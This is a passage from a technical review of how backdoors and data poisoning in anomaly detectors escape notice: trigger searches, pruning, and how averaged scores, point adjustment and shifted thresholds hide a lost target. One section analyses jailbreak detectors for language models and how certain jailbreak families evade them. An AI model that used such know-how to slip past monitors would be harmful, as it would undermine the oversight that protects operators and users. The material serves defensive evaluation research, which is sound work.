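This search isn't enough by itself because clean models can also be sensitive to small changes. In a model poisoned through the rate of backward packets, that feature ranked only 21st when the researchers ordered features by the size of change needed. The gaps between forward packets ranked first, even though nobody had poisoned them.

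The researchers therefore run the same search on a second model with the same architecture. They train it by distillation, a method in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour, using a small subset of data that they trust. For each feature, they then compare two things between the models: the smallest change needed and the highest attack success rate. They divide each difference by the largest difference found for any feature, which gives two values, a and b, between 0 and 1. The final score is

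(a + b + √(a² + b²)) / 3.

A high score means that the suspect model responds to the feature very differently from the trusted one.

| Poisoned feature | Its score | Its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | 1.070 | 1st |
| Backward packet rate | 0.986 | 1st |
| Total time between backward packets | 0.889 | 2nd |

Spelter and colleagues describe the separation as clear in every case, but in the third case the comparison moved an untouched feature, the backward packet rate, from 21st to first, with a score of 0.914. The method is better suited to producing a shortlist of features that may have been altered than to identifying a single one.

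The formula also can't establish whether a model has a backdoor. Because it divides by the largest difference, some feature always has a = 1, so the highest score is at least 0.667 as long as the models differ at all. A clean model would therefore also have a top-ranked suspect. An operator would need to know what scores clean models normally receive, and the paper doesn't report them.

A search that changes one feature at a time may miss a trigger spread across several, as Spelter and colleagues acknowledge. The 80% requirement could also make the search miss triggers that work only occasionally. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly designed and tested defences against backdoors with high attack success rates. A backdoor that lets through 30% of attacks could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

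### Removing the backdoor

Once operators have identified the trigger, they can remove or correct the training records that contain it and retrain the model. Spelter and colleagues don't report results for this method, which requires access to the original data. They tested pruning, which works on the finished model. They find the neurons that respond differently when the trigger is present, disable them one after another until the attack success rate is low enough, and then train the model briefly on new, clean data.

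| Training data poisoned | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases. The exception was the case with a poisoning rate of 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the attack always worked. Spelter and colleagues don't explain why pruning was less effective there. They state that pruning preserved ordinary performance, but again give no table of scores. They tested one dataset and one family of models.

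Pruning also depends on finding the right trigger, because the operator uses the trigger to choose which neurons to prune and to decide when to stop. In the third case above, an operator who relied on the top-ranked feature would have pruned for the wrong trigger, and a low attack success rate for that feature would not have shown that the real backdoor was gone.

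## Averages that conceal one lost kind of anomaly

A backdoor can pass an ordinary test because nothing in the test carries the trigger. An operator whose evaluation set does contain the target anomaly has a better chance of noticing the damage, but can still miss it if the target makes up only a small share of the anomalies in the set. Recall and AUROC average over all the anomalies, so a kind that makes up 2% of them has only a 2% weight in the score.

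### Recall and AUROC as weighted averages

Suppose the anomalies in an evaluation set belong to several kinds, and kind k makes up a share w_k of them. If the detector catches a proportion r_k of that kind, then

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

AUROC can be split in the same way. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) and *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) both define it as an average over all pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. Grouping the pairs by kind of anomaly gives

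AUROC = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …,

where A_k is the AUROC for kind k alone against all the normal inputs. Counting ties as half doesn't change this.

If poisoning affects only one kind of anomaly, which makes up a share w of the anomalies in the test set, overall recall falls by w times the fall in recall on that kind, so it can fall by at most w. AUROC can also fall by at most w, and it falls by the full w only if the detector used to score every anomaly of that kind above every normal input and now scores every one below. If the detector can no longer distinguish that kind from normal data, AUROC on that kind falls from 1 to 0.5 and overall AUROC falls by w/2.

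A lost kind of anomaly can look more normal than the normal data. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) compared detectors on 47 datasets, with and without anomalies in the reference data. On the http dataset, a detector based on distance to the nearest reference points had an AUROC of 0.999 with clean reference data and 0.016 with contaminated data. An anomaly in the reference set gives similar test anomalies a close neighbour, which lowers their anomaly scores. On http this affected nearly all the test anomalies, so the drop was visible in the AUROC. Averaged over all 47 datasets, the same detector's AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.739, which an operator with a clean baseline would also notice.

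To avoid such a drop, an attacker can choose a smaller group. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues designed poisoning that makes a classifier fail on one naturally occurring group of inputs, with no need to add a trigger to those inputs later.

Dahme gives a similar bound for the experiment with vehicle sounds, where losing a whole class lowers accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. The paper uses the class's share of the training data, but the correct limit is its share of the test data. The paper also describes such attacks as provably invisible to anyone monitoring accuracy. The bound doesn't prove this, because whether a drop of two or three percentage points is visible depends on how much accuracy varies between training runs.

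The bound also leaves out damage to other classes. When Dahme relabelled 192 trucks instead of 48, the attack on trucks was no more successful, but overall accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. The extra poison may have affected other vehicles.

### Losing 10 anomalies out of 500

A hypothetical detector catches 450 of 500 anomalies, including all ten of one kind, and raises 50 false alarms. After poisoning, it misses those ten, and nothing else changes.

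| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies caught | 450 | 440 |
| Anomalies missed | 50 | 60 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| F1 | 0.900 | 0.889 |
| Recall on the lost kind | 100% | 0% |

Recall falls by exactly 0.02, the lost kind's share of the anomalies. AUROC falls by at most 0.02, or by about 0.01 if the ten anomalies of that kind become indistinguishable from normal inputs.

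F1, which isn't a weighted average over kinds, is twice the number of anomalies caught divided by the sum of alarms and anomalies. Here F1 is 900/1,000 before the attack and 880/990 after it. When precision and recall are both high, F1 falls by roughly half the lost kind's share. It can fall by more than the full share if the detector catches little else. A detector that raised alarms only on these ten anomalies would have an F1 of 0.039, and losing them would reduce it to zero.

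The loss of a more common kind of anomaly would be harder to hide. If the lost kind made up 100 of the 500 anomalies, F1 would fall from 0.900 to 0.778.

### How much the scores vary without an attack

Whether an operator can notice a 0.011 drop in F1 depends on how much F1 varies when the same detector is retrained on clean data. *LogCDM* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Yoo, 2026) trained a log anomaly detector five times on each of several datasets, using different random seeds. *From Patterns to Threats* (Ogunsusi, 2023) did the same with an autoencoder for industrial network traffic, keeping the training and test data fixed.

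| Detector and data | Score | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| LogCDM, file-system logs (HDFS), split at random | F1 | 0.003 |
| LogCDM, HDFS, split by date | F1 | 0.010 |
| LogCDM, BGL supercomputer logs, split by date | F1 | 0.018 |
| LogCDM, Thunderbird supercomputer logs, split by date | F1 | 0.028 |
| Autoencoder, industrial network traffic | F1 | 0.012 |
| Autoencoder, industrial network traffic | AUROC | 0.034 |

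A drop of 0.011 would stand out on the randomly split HDFS logs, where it is almost four standard deviations. In the other four F1 comparisons, it is about one standard deviation or less, so a single retrained detector could easily show such a drop without an attack.

The LogCDM figures are only a rough guide because some of the paper's averages are incompatible. For BGL, Talukdar and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.875, a mean recall of 0.915 and a mean F1 of 0.870. Precision and recall can't add up to more than about 1.77 when F1 is 0.870, but these add up to 1.79.

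AUROC isn't necessarily steadier than F1. In Ogunsusi's experiment it varied almost three times as much. If the detector went from separating one kind of anomaly perfectly from normal data to being unable to tell the two apart, that kind would have to make up at least about 7% of the anomalies for AUROC to move by one standard deviation.

For most of the detectors Bershtman and Cohen tested on clean reference data, the typical standard deviation across seeds on a single dataset was between 0.7 and 2 percentage points of AUROC, but for two detectors it exceeded 4. Each seed used a new split of the data, so these figures include differences between test sets. An operator who always used the same evaluation set would probably see less variation.

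Some detectors vary much more. In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Koran, Hojjati and Armanfard (2024) trained detectors 25 times on data from the SWaT water plant, changing only the seed. One detector, which predicts each sensor's readings from those of the others, had an F1 below 0.55 in three runs, more than 25% away from its usual value. Another had an F1 above 0.8 in some runs and below 0.3 in others. An operator would probably discard the worst runs before deploying a detector. But Koran and colleagues also found many changes of more than 5% between seeds, and a loss of 10 anomalies in 500 would go unnoticed among them.

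### False-alarm rates that nobody would use

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, has a second weakness that can hide damage even when the evaluation set contains only one kind of anomaly. It averages recall over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, weighting them equally, and most of those rates are too high to use. On the invented water-plant data, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean 980 false alarms alongside at most 200 readings from real attacks. Rates above 10% still carry 90% of the weight in the average, while rates below 1% can add at most 0.01 to AUROC.

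Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC and very different recall at a practical threshold:

- Detector A scores 90% of anomalies above every normal input. The scores of the other 10% are spread in the same way as those of normal inputs.
- Detector B gives every anomaly the same score, and exactly 5% of normal inputs score higher.

Detector A's AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B's is also 0.95, because each anomaly scores higher than 95% of normal inputs.

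| False-alarm rate | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 0% |
| 4% | 90.4% | 0% |
| 6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 100% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detector A catches nine anomalies in ten and detector B catches none. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends AUROC when missing anomalies is the main risk, as in medical diagnosis. That advice is unsafe if a hospital can act on only a few alarms, because AUROC does not reveal that detector B would miss every case.

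The two weaknesses can combine. Suppose one kind makes up 2% of the anomalies, and its members all score above every normal input before poisoning and just below the top 5% of normal inputs afterwards. The AUROC for that kind falls from 1 to 0.95, so overall AUROC falls by only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall on that kind falls from 100% to zero.

One remedy is to calculate the area only for low false-alarm rates. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* does this for rates up to 10% by comparing anomalies with only the highest-scoring tenth of normal sounds. By that measure, detector A would score 0.905 and detector B 0.5. Another remedy is to report recall at the false-alarm rate the operator intends to use. Both remove the influence of impractical thresholds, but they still average over kinds of anomaly, so a rare target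 has as little weight as before.

### One family of jailbreaks among twelve

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found both weaknesses in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers it would normally refuse. The study covers twelve families of jailbreaks and four language models. Its main detector, MTK, compares how the model processes a prompt with how it processes 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. An isolation forest then flags prompts whose pattern differs from that of benign ones. The researchers set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on real users' prompts.

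| Language model | Jailbreak family | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | PAIR, in which another language model refines the prompt | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Llama-2 | SAA, which adds a specially designed ending | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Mistral | JailJudge, a collection of jailbreak prompts | 0.918 | 55.0% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |

On Llama-2, the detector had a slightly higher AUROC for SAA than for PAIR, but it caught less than a sixth as many SAA prompts as PAIR prompts. This result resembles detector B's. Recall on SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because most of the SAA scores were just below the threshold.

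At a stricter false-alarm rate of about 1%, the detector with the higher AUROC caught fewer anomalies. On Llama-3, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over the twelve families and a mean recall of 17.4%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a lower mean AUROC, 0.938, but a mean recall of 41.6%.

Tehabsim and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on the reference prompts. With Mistral, recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across runs with different random seeds, although aggregate AUROC varied relatively little. Recall still ranged from 0% to 100% when they redrew only the reference prompts and kept the test prompts and the isolation forest fixed. The variation between reference sets wasn't consistently larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, so the reference prompts were not always the main cause of the variation in recall.

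A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks, kept the reference set the same size and recalculated the threshold. The first two columns below are averages over three reference sets. The last column is calculated from them, with each family weighted equally.

| Language model | Recall on SAA, before and after | Mean recall on the other eleven families | Mean recall on all twelve |
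|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% | 56.3% → 57.6% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% | 72.0% → 75.0% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% | 46.9% → 11.4% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% | 51.7% → 53.4% |

On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose by almost 100 percentage points, but mean recall rose by only 3. SAA is one of twelve families, so its gain alone would have raised the mean by about 8 points, but losses on the other families cancelled most of that. On Vicuna, mean recall rose by less than 2 points. Replacing the same number of prompts with ordinary malicious ones left recall on SAA at 0.2% on Llama-3 and 0.9% on Vicuna, so the gain on SAA came from the content of the new prompts.

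Mistral is the exception. The replacement reduced recall on most families, and the average revealed it clearly.

The experiments show that changing the reference data can switch detection of one family on or off while the average barely moves. They were not poisoning attacks, however. The researchers resampled or openly replaced reference data, and nobody chose the new prompts to evade detection or keep the average steady. They also replaced an eighth of the reference set, which is more than many attackers could alter, and the experiments don't establish how little data an attacker would need to change.

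### The limits of reporting each kind separately

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each kind of anomaly at the false-alarm rate in use, which removes the weighting that hides the loss of one kind. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) reports AUROC by type of anomaly, and its proposed detector scored 0.824 on one type of image anomaly and 0.540 on another. An equal-weight average of 0.682 would hide that difference.

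But separate reporting requires someone to label each anomaly by kind, and those labels can be too broad. If an operator groups attacks by the tank they affect, each tank's recall is still a weighted average over different attack methods. In another test by Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector for Llama-3 caught only 0.7% of 850 harmful requests written in the SAA style. After the researchers removed the specially designed endings, it caught 96.9% of the same requests. A single category for harmful requests would have combined these two results.

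Narrower categories contain fewer examples, which makes estimates of recall less precise. One of the twelve jailbreak families had 19 prompts, and the detector for Llama-2 caught 14 of them (73.7%). The 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from about 51% to 88%. An operator who tracks dozens of small categories will also see some large drops by chance. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* treats reliable estimation from few anomalies as an open question and says that the answer depends on the application.

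Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty because they choose the target, which an operator usually doesn't know. *WeiDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned intrusion detectors that several parties train together, reports accuracy on the attacked class alongside F1. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that the F1 of poisoned malware classifiers stayed nearly constant except in some heavily poisoned conditions, and concluded that revealing the problem would require a purpose-built evaluation.

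Attacks on finished detectors pose the same problem. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* reports a further test of the unpoisoned hydraulic-system detector, which had many blind spots despite catching most random corruptions. When the researchers changed sensor readings in random directions, the detector raised an alarm in a median of 95.9% of cases. When they chose changes to affect a particular monitoring task while disturbing the detector as little as possible, the median was 49.2%. An evaluation using random corruptions would have greatly overestimated the detector's ability to catch a deliberate attack.

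The study also offers a way to search for weak points without knowing the attacker's choice. The researchers ranked combinations of sensors and tasks by how little evidence a harmful change would leave, then tested the highest-ranked ones with simulated attacks. Their first ten tests found a median of four successful attacks, while ten tests in random order found none. Ranking only by the size of the effect on the task also found four. The method needs access to the detector and to the models for the monitoring tasks, and it can only rank the tasks and sensor combinations that the operator includes.

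## Time-series scores that credit a whole event for one alarm

Recall also depends on what counts as one anomaly. In sensor data, an anomaly usually lasts for many readings. If an attacker reports a false tank level for ten minutes, at one reading per second, the data contain 600 anomalous readings but only one attack. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the task as finding contiguous segments of abnormal behaviour.

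Ordinary F1 counts each of the 600 readings separately. This can understate a detector's usefulness, because one alarm may be enough for an operator to act and some readings during an attack look normal. In 2018 Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment, which gives a detector full credit for an anomalous interval if it flags any point in it. Many researchers adopted this rule, and some reported only adjusted scores.

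### How point adjustment changes the result

Point adjustment rewrites the detector's output before anyone calculates F1:

1. Compare each anomaly score with the threshold, which gives "alarm" or "no alarm" at every time step.
2. Check each labelled anomalous interval for at least one alarm.
3. If there is one, change every step in that interval to "alarm".
4. Calculate precision, recall and F1 from the changed output.

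The adjustment changes nothing outside the labelled intervals, so the number of false alarms stays the same. The adjusted scores are therefore never lower than the ordinary ones.

Suppose a test set contains five anomalous intervals of 100 steps each. A clean detector flags the first 90 steps of each interval, and a poisoned one flags only the last step. Each raises 50 false alarms.

| | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
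|---|---|---|
| Anomalous steps flagged | 450 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Ordinary recall | 90% | 1% |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| Adjusted recall | 100% | 100% |
| Adjusted F1 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Delay before the first alarm | 0 steps | 99 steps |

The two detectors have the same adjusted F1. Poisoning raises the miss rate from 10% to 99% if the operator counts time steps, but leaves it at zero if the operator counts events. A late alarm might not matter for a bearing that wears out over months, but an alarm in the last second of an attack comes too late to stop it.

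Adjusted F1 does fall when a detector raises no alarms in an interval, and would drop to 0.842 if the poisoned detector behaved like the clean one on four intervals and missed the fifth completely. But a chance false alarm inside the missed interval can restore the credit. Suppose poisoning makes the target anomaly indistinguishable from normal data, and the detector raises false alarms independently at 1% of steps. The probability that at least one falls within a 100-step interval is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For a 500-step interval, it is over 99%. These probabilities would be lower if false alarms came in clusters.

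Adjusted recall also gives long events more weight. If one attack lasts 1,000 steps and four last 25 steps each, missing a short one lowers adjusted recall from 100% to only 97.7%, although the detector has missed one attack in five.

### Random scores that beat trained detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed how much difference stray alarms can make. They replaced the detector with random numbers between 0 and 1. If the threshold is δ, all L scores in an interval stay below it with a probability of δ^L, so the chance of full credit is 1 − δ^L. (The paper's formula also divides δ^L by the share of anomalous steps, which would make recall negative for short intervals.)

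The table applies this to a dataset in which 5% of steps are anomalous, using expected counts and a suitable threshold for each interval length.

| Interval length | False-alarm rate | Chance of full credit | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2% | 87% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 500 steps | 1% | 99% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 steps | 0.1% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Kim and colleagues then compared random scores with seven trained detectors on five benchmarks: two from water testbeds (SWaT and WADI), two from NASA spacecraft (MSL and SMAP) and one from computer servers (SMD). They used published results where possible and set each method's threshold to the value that gave its best score.

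| Dataset | Random scores, ordinary F1 | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Best trained detector, adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.216 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| WADI | 0.109 | 0.965 | 0.855 |
| MSL | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| SMAP | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| SMD | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.944 |

Random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on every dataset except SMD, where anomalies are rarer and the intervals average only 90 steps. Without the adjustment, random scores had about the same F1 as a monitor that raises an alarm at every step.

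Ordinary F1 can also be high for a detector that has learned nothing. On SWaT, an untrained network with random weights had an ordinary F1 of 0.789, higher than five of the seven trained detectors. Such a network outputs values close to zero, so its anomaly score mostly reflects how large the readings are, which is enough to catch many crude attacks. Poisoning could therefore erase most of what a detector had learned about normal operation and still leave its ordinary F1 on SWaT near 0.79.

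Point adjustment is still used. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports adjusted F1 for a new detector alongside two other scores, and acknowledges that adjusted F1 can overestimate performance.

### Which properties the score lacks

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, defined nine properties that a score should have and checked 37 scores against them. None had all nine. They proved that point-adjusted F1 has three:

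- It rises when the detector catches an anomaly it would otherwise have missed.
- It doesn't depend on when false alarms occur within a normal stretch.
- It falls when the detector raises a false alarm in a stretch that previously had none, even if the detector also flags more of an anomaly it had already caught.

Three of the six properties that adjusted F1 lacks concern repeated alarms within one anomaly and the number and length of false alarms. The other three matter more for hidden damage. Adjusted F1 doesn't rise when the detector flags more of an anomaly, raises its first alarm earlier, or places more of its alarms near the start.

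Ordinary F1 rises when a detector flags more of an anomaly, so it revealed the damage in the earlier example. But it doesn't measure how early an alarm comes either. If a clean detector flags steps 1 to 50 of each interval and a poisoned one flags steps 51 to 100, both scores stay the same even though every alarm comes 50 steps later.

Wagner and colleagues propose a new score, LARM, that has all nine properties. However, the properties specify only whether a score rises or falls, not by how much. In the example with five intervals, the delay lowers LARM's credit for detections from about 1 to 0.5 under its default settings, while each separate false alarm subtracts at least 2, so one fewer false alarm would more than offset the delay. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0, which is higher than the score of one that caught all five attacks but raised a single false alarm. A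 second version, ALARM, penalizes false alarms less, and by default one detected anomaly offsets two of them.

### The main replacements

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which applies point adjustment only if the detector flags more than K% of an anomalous interval. K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment, and K = 100 gives ordinary F1. With K = 20, the clean detector in the example keeps its adjusted F1 of 0.952, while the poisoned one drops to 0.018. But a detector that flagged only the last 21 steps would still score 0.952, even though its first alarm came 79 steps late. Researchers can avoid choosing K by averaging F1 over all values of K from 0 to 100. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores.

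A more direct remedy for late alarms is to give credit only if the detector raises an alarm within the first k steps of an anomaly. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes this variant, but when any warning during an anomaly is enough, it recommends combining the share of events detected with ordinary precision. In the example, this composite score falls from 0.947 to 0.167 entirely because of lower precision, as there are now 50 false alarms and only five correct ones. Without false alarms, both detectors would score 1.

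Range-based F1 compares whole intervals of alarms with whole anomalies. It can give more weight to some parts of an anomaly, such as its beginning, so the result depends on the weights the evaluator chooses.

Affiliation F1 uses the distance in time between alarms and anomalies, so an alarm just outside a labelled interval still earns credit. This helps when the labels are imprecise, but it can also hide late detection.

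Volume-under-the-surface (VUS) scores extend the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves. They add a buffer around each labelled interval, calculate the area for a range of buffer widths and combine the results. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR summarise performance across all thresholds, so, like AUROC, they can remain high when the detector performs badly at the threshold in use.

### A stress test of the replacements

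Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill could do well on these newer scores. The main dataset was the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 time series with one anomaly each. The fake detectors made 41 attempts per series in total, outputting random noise, random walks, spikes at random or regular times, or a constant value. Lyu compared their results with the best result from six real detectors on the same series.

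A score counted as inflated on a series if the fake detector reached at least 90% of the best real result. Lyu called a score gameable if this happened on at least 25% of series. The table shows the share of series with inflated scores when someone reports a single random attempt, the best of 10 or the best of 41.

| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
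| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With one attempt, none of the replacement scores was gameable on UCR or the five other benchmarks. Taking the best of three attempts made affiliation F1 gameable, and taking the best of 9 to 11 did the same for the ROC-based scores. At the best of 41, affiliation F1 was inflated on more series than point-adjusted F1, which was inflated on about 76% of them.

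The difference comes from how random results vary. With one short anomaly per series, the AUROC of a random score varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can be high. The AUPRC of a random score is usually close to the share of anomalous steps, typically 0.34% in this archive, and so far below a good detector's. The median affiliation F1 of a single random attempt is much higher, at 0.68.

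There were exceptions. The area under a range-based precision–recall curve was inflated on 52% of UCR series, but the real detectors also scored poorly on those series. On NAB, a benchmark with a much higher share of anomalous steps, VUS-PR reached 25% and range-based F1 reached 35% at the best of 41. On SMD, where the real detectors performed well, affiliation F1 reached only 7%.

The study is a single-author preprint. Lyu used the original code for the published scores and reproduced several known results before testing, which makes a basic calculation error less likely. The tests did not include the SWaT or WADI water data.

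Operators can create the same problem without meaning to deceive anyone. If they retrain a detector several times and deploy the run with the highest AUROC, the score they report is also the best of several attempts. When poisoned data damages every run, each extra run makes it more likely that at least one damaged model scores well.

Lyu also measured how far alarms could be from the anomaly before a score dropped, a test closer to the late alarms in the example. Affiliation F1 stayed within 2% of the best real detector's result even when the alarms were off by four times the typical anomaly length. The ROC-based scores stayed within 10% at up to twice that length, and the other scores only at up to half that length.

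### From unskilled detectors to poisoned ones

These experiments tested detectors with no skill or with misplaced alarms, but no poisoned detectors. The link between point adjustment and hidden poisoning damage is therefore inferred from how the score works. The example with five intervals shows that such damage is possible, but not that an attacker could train a real detector to respond only at the end of an attack.

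A score that is low for random guessing can also fail to reveal poisoning, because a poisoned detector may fail on only one target. If the example's test set were ten times larger and poisoning delayed the alarm in one of its 50 intervals until the last step, adjusted F1 wouldn't change and ordinary F1 would fall by only 0.01.

Kravchik and colleagues poisoned the water-plant detector to prevent any alarm during the attack, not just to delay one. Point adjustment gives no credit for an attack that raises no alarm, so if the evaluation set contained this one, adjusted recall would fall by the attack's full share of the anomalous steps.

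## Shifted thresholds and contaminated validation data

Kravchik and colleagues changed the anomaly scores that their detector gave to a chosen attack. An attacker can also raise the threshold without changing the anomaly scores. This doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the anomaly scores.

AUROC also fails to reveal poisoning that shrinks all the scores while the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 0.2 scores normal readings at 0.1 and an attack at 0.3. If poisoning halves every score, AUROC is still 1, but the attack now scores 0.15 and raises no alarm.

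### Raising a percentile threshold

An operator with no labelled attacks can set the threshold at a high percentile of the anomaly scores on the training data. Suppose 10,000 clean training scores are all below 9 and their 99th percentile is 6. The detector raises an alarm at any score above 6, so about 1% of normal inputs cause false alarms.

An attacker now adds 200 points that each score 9, and the operator recalculates the threshold without refitting the model. The lowest 99% of the 10,200 scores include all 10,000 clean ones and 98 of the new ones, so the 99th percentile is 9. The table shows the effect on an invented evaluation set of 200 anomalies and 10,000 normal inputs that score like the clean training data. Of the anomalies, 120 score above 9, 60 between 6 and 9, and 20 below 6.

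| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 100 | 0 |
| Anomalies caught | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall on anomalies scoring between 6 and 9 | 100% | 0% |

The threshold shift leaves AUROC unchanged because it doesn't change any input's anomaly score. F1 is also unchanged, but only because the gain in precision cancels the loss in recall in this example. An operator who watched AUROC, F1 and the false-alarm rate would conclude that the detector had improved.

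The attacker needed only 102 of the 200 points, because the threshold reaches 9 once poison makes up more than 1% of the data. With a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, 11 points would be enough. The higher percentile, which causes fewer false alarms, is therefore easier to poison.

Retraining only on data that raised no alarm would block this attack. The detector would discard the poison, and because every accepted point would score 6 or less, no percentile of the accepted scores could exceed 6. A threshold set at the mean plus three standard deviations can still rise under this filtering. If the clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 3. Once points scoring just under 3 make up 10% of the data, the threshold rises to about 4.2.

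Accidental contamination can raise a threshold in the same way. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies detectors that compare each new input's anomaly score with those of a supposedly normal calibration set. Suppose the operator wants a false-alarm rate of 1% and has 1,000 calibration inputs, but 50 of them are anomalies with the highest scores. A new input then raises an alarm only if it scores higher than all but nine of the 1,000. No normal input will do so, and only about a fifth of new anomalies of the same kind will. In the paper's experiments, contamination likewise pushes false alarms well below the intended rate and can substantially reduce detection. The paper's explanation assumes that the contaminating anomalies usually score higher than normal data and that nobody chose them adversarially. An attacker who wanted more false alarms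 could instead add points with low scores.

### Why the best possible F1 hides the shift

Researchers often report a detector's highest F1 across all thresholds, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared trained detectors with random scores. This best F1 depends only on the anomaly scores and the labels, so it stays the same when the operator's threshold changes.

In the example above, suppose a threshold of 7 would catch 170 anomalies and raise 20 false alarms. F1 at that threshold is 0.87 both before and after the poisoning. The best F1 reported would therefore be at least 0.87 each time, although the deployed detector never uses a threshold of 7.

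Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026), in *The Threshold Paradox*, criticise the related practice of using the test set's labels to choose a threshold. They used MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of manufactured objects and materials in 15 categories. Some of its test images show obvious defects but are labelled "good", including a cracked hazelnut and a zip with misaligned teeth. A threshold chosen to best match these labels will tend to let such defects through, and the test will count each missed defect as a correct result.

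The researchers also tested what happens when the labelled anomalies don't cover everything the detector will encounter. With only 10% of the anomalies available for choosing the threshold, the detector missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws. In tiles, it detected every defect when all the types were available, but when the researchers withheld two kinds of surface damage, it missed 28 of the 30 defects of those kinds. Nobody poisoned these detectors, but an attacker could benefit from the same weakness if the validation data lacked the target anomaly.

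(The paper describes choosing the threshold that maximises AUROC, which no threshold can do, so the researchers presumably chose a point on the ROC curve.)

Their alternative uses normal images alone. They reserve a quarter of the normal training images, estimate the distribution of anomaly scores on them and set the threshold at the 97.5th percentile. The change made a large difference to Dinomaly, an existing detector, and a small one to their own:

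| Detector | F1, threshold from test labels | F1, threshold from normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Cools and colleagues' detector | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Dinomaly's lower F1 came from false alarms, since its recall was 1.00 with the second threshold. That threshold gives a more realistic estimate of how a detector will perform without labelled anomalies. However, it depends on a percentile of supposedly normal data, so an attacker can raise it if more than about 2.5% of the reserved images are poison with high scores.

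### Poisoned thresholds in smart meters

*Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) examines a detector that looks for false readings from household electricity meters. Each day, the detector calculates the ratio between the harmonic and arithmetic means across 200 homes. It compares this ratio with its usual value for that day of the year and adds up any deviations beyond a safe margin over a sliding window of days. If the sum passes an upper or lower threshold, the detector raises an alarm. It learns the two thresholds by fitting one constant to the positive sums in the training data and another to the negative sums.

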